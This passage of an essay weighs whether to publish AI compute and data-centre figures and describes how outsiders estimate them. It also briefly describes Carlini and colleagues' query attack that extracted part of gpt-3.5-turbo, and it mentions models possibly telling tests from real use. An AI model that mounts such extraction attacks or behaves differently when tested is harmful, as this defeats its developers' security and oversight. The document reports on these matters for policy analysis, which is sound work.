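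As AI does more of the work in AI research, the initial day's acceleration could lead to more, because a better model that arrives early could help build the next one. Christiano considered this and thought it cancelled out, since AI systems doing research would make later time more valuable but also harder to get back. In the formula, *v* would rise and *r* would fall by the same proportion. That works if *r* stays positive, but if acceleration compounds strongly enough to push *r* below zero, a higher *v* makes the result worse.

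A publication that prompts someone to have an idea brings the advance forward by very little if many others are about to have the same idea. Christiano gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and people inside OpenAI had discussed it before training the model.

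### Whether better preparation makes up for it

Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress, and called this a wild guess. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. If it cut the risk by 20%, the faster progress would add back 2% to 4%. This estimate covers AI capabilities in general and doesn't depend on agents being safe or neglected.

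He expected benefits from informing several kinds of reader about AI capabilities. Developers who underestimate their systems invest too little in security and may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what AI can do. Reckless policies also become harder to defend once the capabilities are clear.

He gave several reasons for expecting the harm to be much smaller. One was his view that time lost now is partly regained later, when it is more valuable. He also argued that enthusiasm has diminishing returns. The people who want to scale AI as quickly as possible were already running short of compute, money and trained scientists, so additional enthusiasts speed things up less than proportionally. These people also learn the least from published results because they use the models every day, while policymakers and other outsiders learn the most.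 He added that so many things affect the pace of AI that most of them can't have a very large effect, and that people who worry about acceleration often seem to attribute far more than 100% of the variation to the causes they focus on.

Christiano had helped set up the team whose work he was defending. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments supported the same conclusion, and said he had backed the project because he already believed them. That is a fair answer, but the ratio is still one sympathetic person's guess, and it depends heavily on governments using what they learn. If they don't, most of the benefit disappears, while developers can still use the results to improve their models.

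Publishing figures on compute and spending is probably less beneficial than publishing a demonstration of something dangerous, because a number of FLOP is a less direct warning. Regulators still need compute figures to apply compute thresholds, and forecasters use them to anticipate advances. The risk of speeding up development depends heavily on what is published. The training compute of a model already on sale gives competitors a rough idea of how efficient its developer is, but little else. A detailed analysis of which shortage most limits AI, such as memory or electricity, is more useful to someone deciding what to build next.

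A reader who later reviewed Christiano's post thought it was bad to share techniques for training base models but good to share test results. Most input figures fall between the two. They are less like techniques than critics of publication tend to suppose, because knowing that a training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't help anyone reduce that amount.

Christiano didn't think withholding information was a safe default, because limiting public understanding could also have catastrophic consequences. He thought people had to compare their best estimates of the harm from sharing and from withholding. He also thought a small group shouldn't act alone against the general view of the risks, but he believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information.

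### The worry about helping rivals

A company or government may object to publication even if it doesn't mind AI arriving sooner, because the figures could help a rival. Bostrom calls this a competitiveness hazard if the rival is a competitor who doesn't necessarily mean harm, and an enemy hazard if the rival may be hostile.

Companies mostly fear that publication will hurt their own business. When SpaceX's filing showed how much Anthropic was paying for compute and when the contract could end, rivals learned something about Anthropic's costs and its dependence on one supplier. That hurts Anthropic, but other developers might use the knowledge to offer their customers lower prices. It hurts everyone only if the stronger competition makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because developers spend less time on safety.

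Governments' usual worry is that figures published in one country will help another catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of international technology races, gives this worry some support. In its model, if two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Information that helps it catch up could therefore put everyone at risk. But a compute total would help much less than a training method or a stolen model.

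Some people think that openness helps a country against its rivals. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a critical post, summarises a 1989 essay by Arthur Kantrowitz. He argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, and that open societies therefore develop better technology than secretive ones. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information people need to make public decisions. In a country that regulates AI by compute, that could include compute figures but leave out most technical methods.

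Knowing where a rival stands can also change how much risk people take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to a rival and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary between 0 and *μ*, so the higher *μ* is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting safety.

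The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Real developers know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the last two columns are relevant here. Between bitter rivals, sharing this information raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader with a close competitor learns that it must cut corners to stay ahead. In the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more, the same disclosure reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

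Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest result always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, using two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. If *k* is a state's performance after subtracting its spending on safety, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

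Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and more than 99% when *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close may drastically reduce safety to win. The first effect outweighs the second when luck matters enough.

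It is unclear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and much of AI progress has come from running known designs at a larger scale. But Mertens and colleagues found very large differences in how efficiently developers use compute, so a lead in compute alone may not decide much. Because of these differences, publishing compute figures would give rivals only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, somewhere between the private and public cases in these models.

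People may not respond to a wide gap as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which offered a chance to catch up. They also considered their opponent's choice in the previous round. A chart showing that a company is far behind could have the same effect on its managers, though people playing an idealised game have little to lose from a disaster.

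Secrecy can also encourage a race, because people may overestimate a rival whose progress they can't see. The United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, as reported by Newsweek in 1947, saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." A developer might hurry in the same way if it wrongly believed a competitor had finished a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, and a reliable published estimate of the competitor's compute would correct that mistake.

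Racing can also lead to more secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks, and that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Armstrong and colleagues' model favours keeping capabilities private when enmity is high, but they point out that secrecy can prevent rivals from building enough trust to agree to stop cutting corners.

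## Whether the figures can be kept secret

Withholding a figure achieves little if outsiders can work out roughly the same number, as they often can for data centres and chips. A single model's training compute is much harder to work out from outside, and a training method is harder still.

### Counting cooling units from above

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, and the equipment that expels the heat has to stand outdoors. Construction also involves thousands of people from many firms. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI points out that building on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan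 Project was.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how to estimate a site's computing power. Researchers find the site through news, permits or free low-resolution images, then buy sharper pictures and count the cooling units. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

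IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and network. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The number of chips follows from the power:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead)

The server overhead, a factor of about 1.74 for a recent NVIDIA system, covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking around each chip. If the cooling units imply 100 megawatts and each chip draws 1,200 watts, the site has room for about 48,000 chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that is 120,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers don't see the chips themselves, so unless the owner has named them, they infer the type from what the company was buying shortly before the building opened.

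Permits and power connections give separate estimates of a data centre's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a permit that lists them. The plans for one of the data centres in Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier include 238 generators. Substations, which connect a site to the grid, are visible from above. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building's total capacity between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it chose 147.

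Epoch AI's model estimated the cooling capacity of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, based on seven towers with two fans each. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was less than 1% off. The only other comparison with a true cooling capacity was also nearly perfect. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on its reference data, so these tests weren't fully independent, and they checked cooling rather than computing. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

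Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Researchers also miss many sites. In early December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and so are Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

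The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that the images cannot show the inside of a building, but finds them good enough to estimate capacity roughly and check companies' claims. At both sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, official announcements did not match what was visible on the ground.

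### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used these methods on a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the site, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* notes, so its existence wasn't secret. But the main finding was that the site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is unlikely to have chosen to publicise that comparison, and Cottier and Bye didn't need its cooperation to make it.

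The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had far too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of them were apparently running. One image showed water vapour above a tower, and others showed coloured ghosting around the fans. Moving blades cause this ghosting because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

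For the fourth building, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, relied on a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion filing around 23 September. The researchers allowed three more months for installing servers. The entry puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, well below 286. Part of the difference is the idle fourth building, which should add 46 megawatts. The rest comes from a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area.

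Cottier and Bye then had to guess which chips were in the racks. They assumed that Huawei's chips go into service four months after sale, and estimated from sales that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Xataka reports a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators, which support the power estimate but provide no information about the chips.

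The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, but even the top is far below the capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. Across the interval, Horinger would have between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Outsiders couldn't determine the exact number because Huawei was silent about its chips, but they could still tell roughly how far behind the site was.

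### Estimating all the chips from sales

Satellite researchers miss many sites, so estimates of total capacity usually start from chip sales. For NVIDIA and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides reported revenue among the different chips, then divides each chip's revenue by its price to get the number sold. If a company earned $60 billion from chips at $30,000 each, it sold two million of them. If the average price was instead $40,000, it sold only 1.5 million.

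Epoch AI works out who owns the chips by using analysts' estimates to divide NVIDIA's sales among the large cloud companies. It checks these estimates against capital expenditure and adjusts for the discounts that big buyers get. Most chip makers don't disclose exact sales, though Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA has disclosed the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened.

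A national total is harder to estimate, because companies can smuggle chips in or rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's two-part article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two writers used different methods and didn't compare results until both had finished. One added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000, assumed that this was 20% of the whole stock, and also got 2.8 million.

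The agreement between these independent methods is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the 20% is little better than a guess. ChinaTalk gives a common range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, and was confident only that its own figure had the right order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

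### Inferring a model from its speed, price and scores

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from how fast it generates text, because the chips have to read the parameters in use from memory for each token. They measure the tokens generated per second, guess the hardware, and divide the chips' total memory speed by the token rate. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second on eight chips that can each read 8 terabytes a second. The chips can read at most 640 gigabytes per token, so with one byte per parameter the model can use at most 640 billion parameters at a time. If the chips read at only a third of their theoretical speed, the estimate falls to about 210 billion.

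In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, used the price and speed of OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate that it had around 200 billion parameters. The original GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion, and OpenAI confirmed neither number.

Several hidden choices can make this method's estimates wrong. A developer can have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, which makes the large model look smaller than it is. Serving more users on the same chips slows each answer and makes the model look bigger. A mixture-of-experts model may use only a small fraction of its parameters at a time. Price is a poorer guide than speed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers, so anyone who assumed its prices were double its costs would have overestimated the costs more than threefold.

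Outsiders have measured part of a closed model exactly at least once. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen queries to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from only a few thousand internal values. The researchers collected enough answers to count how many were mathematically independent, which gave them the number of internal values. OpenAI confirmed the number, which narrows the range of possible model sizes but doesn't determine the size. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

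Researchers can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know, but the estimate can be badly wrong. If Meta had withheld the training compute of Llama 3 8B, an outsider comparing it with the weaker Falcon 180B would have overestimated its compute by a factor of more than five. Using a model from the same year and developer for comparison would help, but a developer's newest model may well use a method that none of its earlier models used.

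Nobody seems to have published a training compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks in November, but its recent publications don't include a compute estimate for either.

### What outsiders still can't see

The size of a data centre gives only an upper limit on the compute it can contribute to any one training run. If Colossus 2 used all its chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or seven times Grok 4's training compute. The real run might use a tenth of the site or several sites together, and these would look much the same from above.

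Outsiders often don't even know whose models a site runs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents but describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

The split between research and serving customers is harder to estimate than total compute, because chips give off heat in either use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use, regardless of who owns the chips. Outsiders also have Anthropic's accounts. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the accounts allow only a rough division of that spending by purpose.

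Insiders can reveal a site's purpose when satellite images can't. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources said the company would use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Satellite images could later confirm the power supply, but they couldn't show whether DeepSeek had since decided to use the chips for training.

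Training methods cannot be photographed. They mostly spread when employees change jobs, when developers publish papers, or when a rival trains on a model's outputs, and keeping compute figures secret would not prevent any of these.

### If one group or one company keeps quiet

If Epoch stopped publishing its data-centre estimates, others could still make them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies, and that satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Investors and rival developers could easily afford both. Academics, journalists and small public agencies would lose the most, although they are the least likely to use the figures to build AI faster.

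The attack on gpt-3.5-turbo shows that one group's restraint may not keep a figure secret for long. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the number they had found, and they agreed. Within days, Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues, who had independently developed a similar method, published an estimate of it, about 4,096. Restraint is more likely to keep a figure secret when nobody else is studying the question, as may have been true of some projects Epoch dropped in its first year.

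A company can keep more secret, because it has information that nobody else has. OpenAI has withheld GPT-4's training compute since March 2023, and outsiders still have only estimates. But a company's suppliers have their own reasons to publish. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe, which develops the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an annual report. SpaceX's share sale revealed what Anthropic was paying for compute.

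Employees and investors may also reveal figures. A leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made claims about the company's hardware public in 2026. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares several of them with technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. The leak was a clearer case of unwelcome disclosure than Horinger, because Huawei had announced its own site.

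### If all the developers keep quiet together

In early 1939, before the atomic bomb existed, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish experiments on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others soon did too. In 1940, with Europe at war, the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium, and authors and journals voluntarily held back the sensitive ones.

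This kept important details secret. In May 1940, Louis Turner submitted a paper on getting nuclear fuel from the common form of uranium, and it wasn't published until 1946. German physicists never saw an accurate American measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. After a mistaken measurement of their own, they concentrated on heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much that mattered.

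But the silence itself suggested secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery about uranium that he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published in 1940. He found none, and he noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded, from the journals alone, that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the work there, so Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive.

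If all AI developers withheld their compute figures, nobody would learn much from the silence, because everyone already knows what they are building and several of them already publish no figures. If developers suddenly stopped publishing about one technique, rivals would learn more, because they would know which technique to investigate, although they would still have to make it work.

It would be hard for all AI companies to keep their figures secret because some gain by publishing them. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took only about 2.8 million chip-hours, which made its methods look very efficient. Elon Musk has posted about the size of xAI's data centres several times. Any company that releases a model's weights also reveals the model's number of parameters.

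An agreement among AI developers to withhold these figures might be illegal in the United States. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an order against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists said they were protecting patients from bad decisions about treatment, and the court rejected this defence. AI developers would presumably say they were protecting the public, so they might need Congress to exempt them before they made an agreement. Each company can still decide on its own to publish nothing.

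### If a state keeps the secret

A state can punish people for revealing its secrets, but it can't easily remove every public trace of those secrets. In 1954 the fuel for America's new hydrogen bombs was secret. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, listed the likely materials, looked up which companies produced them and followed their share prices. By his later account, shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen from two or three dollars to about thirteen in a few months. He circulated a memo that correctly named lithium, and two days later he had to withdraw it.

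The economist Joseph Newhard repeated the study in 2014. He found that the shares rose 48% in the three weeks after the large bomb test of 1 March 1954 and 461% over the year. Alchian remembered the main rise as coming before the test, so his account may not be exact. Withdrawing the memo hid Alchian's reasoning, but the share prices were still in the newspapers. Share prices would be less useful for estimating compute, because Alchian only had to choose between a few materials, while someone estimating a training run's compute needs a quantity.

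A state could probably hide a fairly large AI data centre if it accepted the extra cost. xAI trained Grok 4 on chips equal to about 100,000 H100s. The same capacity would need about 84 megawatts of IT power if it used NVIDIA chips that each equal 2.5 H100s and draw 1,200 watts, and outsiders could overlook a site that small. But Epoch AI calculated that on current trends the largest run two years later would need 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That would take about 2.1 gigawatts, or more than 20 sites of 100 megawatts each. A state could spread a run over that many sites, but it would have to connect them, and each site would add workers and power lines that someone could notice.

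China controls what its companies publish much more tightly than the United States does, yet American researchers measured Horinger, partly with the help of a Chinese local government. If the United States banned public estimates of its own data centres, China could still measure them with its own satellites, but American academics and most members of Congress would know less.

### What the law can restrict

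Private companies mainly use contracts and trade-secret law to keep these figures secret. A confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who takes its secrets by improper means, but it expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. An outsider who calculates a model's size from its speed is therefore unlikely to break the law, though the service's terms of use may forbid some kinds of testing.

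The law on aerial photographs is less settled. In 1970 a federal appeals court let the chemical company DuPont sue two photographers who had flown over its unfinished methanol plant in Texas, where pictures could reveal a secret process. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect DuPont to put a roof over a building site. An AI developer would probably have a weaker case than DuPont did, because a data centre's cooling units stand in the open for as long as it operates and commercial satellites now photograph almost everywhere.

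A government can restrict the satellite companies instead. Under a 1996 law, American companies may not sell images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. For years the limit was two metres per pixel, but in 2020 officials relaxed it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling sharper images. Epoch AI finds images of 30 centimetres or better helpful for counting fans, so even a 40-centimetre limit could make its power estimates less accurate. But Epoch buys images from Vantor, an American company, and Airbus, a European one, so an American limit would not be enough.

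American classification rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could cover a training run for the military but not a private developer's ordinary work. Officials can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but these orders cover methods rather than figures. Export controls can stop a developer from sending some technology abroad, though they generally exempt information that is already public.

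Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret even if a private person works it out. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government used the Act to seek to stop a monthly magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had based it on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. In September a Madison, Wisconsin, newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much the same ideas. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November.

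The injunction delayed the article by more than half a year and made it famous. A judge would have less reason to stop someone publishing a compute estimate, since a FLOP count contains no instructions for building anything. American courts very rarely block publication in advance, and no statute restricts AI training figures the way the Atomic Energy Act restricts bomb designs. Congress could pass one, but it wouldn't bind foreign researchers or governments.

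Control over the figures varies widely from one to the next:

| Figure | Who holds it | Outside route | Who could suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a closed model | developer, and its cloud supplier in part | scores of similar models, size and tokens, an upper limit from available chips | developer, except where a regulator can demand it |
| Parameters of a closed model | developer | speed, price and carefully chosen queries | developer, by limiting what its service returns |
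| Split between research and serving | developer | accounts and insiders | developer, though less completely once it sells shares |
| Unpublished training methods | developer and its staff | total gains minus the effect of compute, departing staff | developer, probably for a limited time |
| AI research automation | developer and any embedded evaluators | staff accounts, but no good measurement | developer |
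| Power of a large data centre | owner, builders, power company and local officials | satellite images, permits and substations | nobody completely, though a state could hide smaller sites |
| Chips at one site | owner and chip supplier | power, opening date and chip sales | owner, in part |
| Total chips sold | chip makers | revenue, customs records and analysts | chip makers and their governments, in part |
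| Hardware price-performance | chip makers and buyers | datasheets and market prices | almost nobody, for chips on general sale |
| Compute spending | developer, suppliers and lenders | securities filings and leaks | an unlisted developer, if its suppliers also stay silent |
| Capital expenditure | owner of the data centres and chips | published accounts, or cost estimates from a site's power | an unlisted owner, in part |
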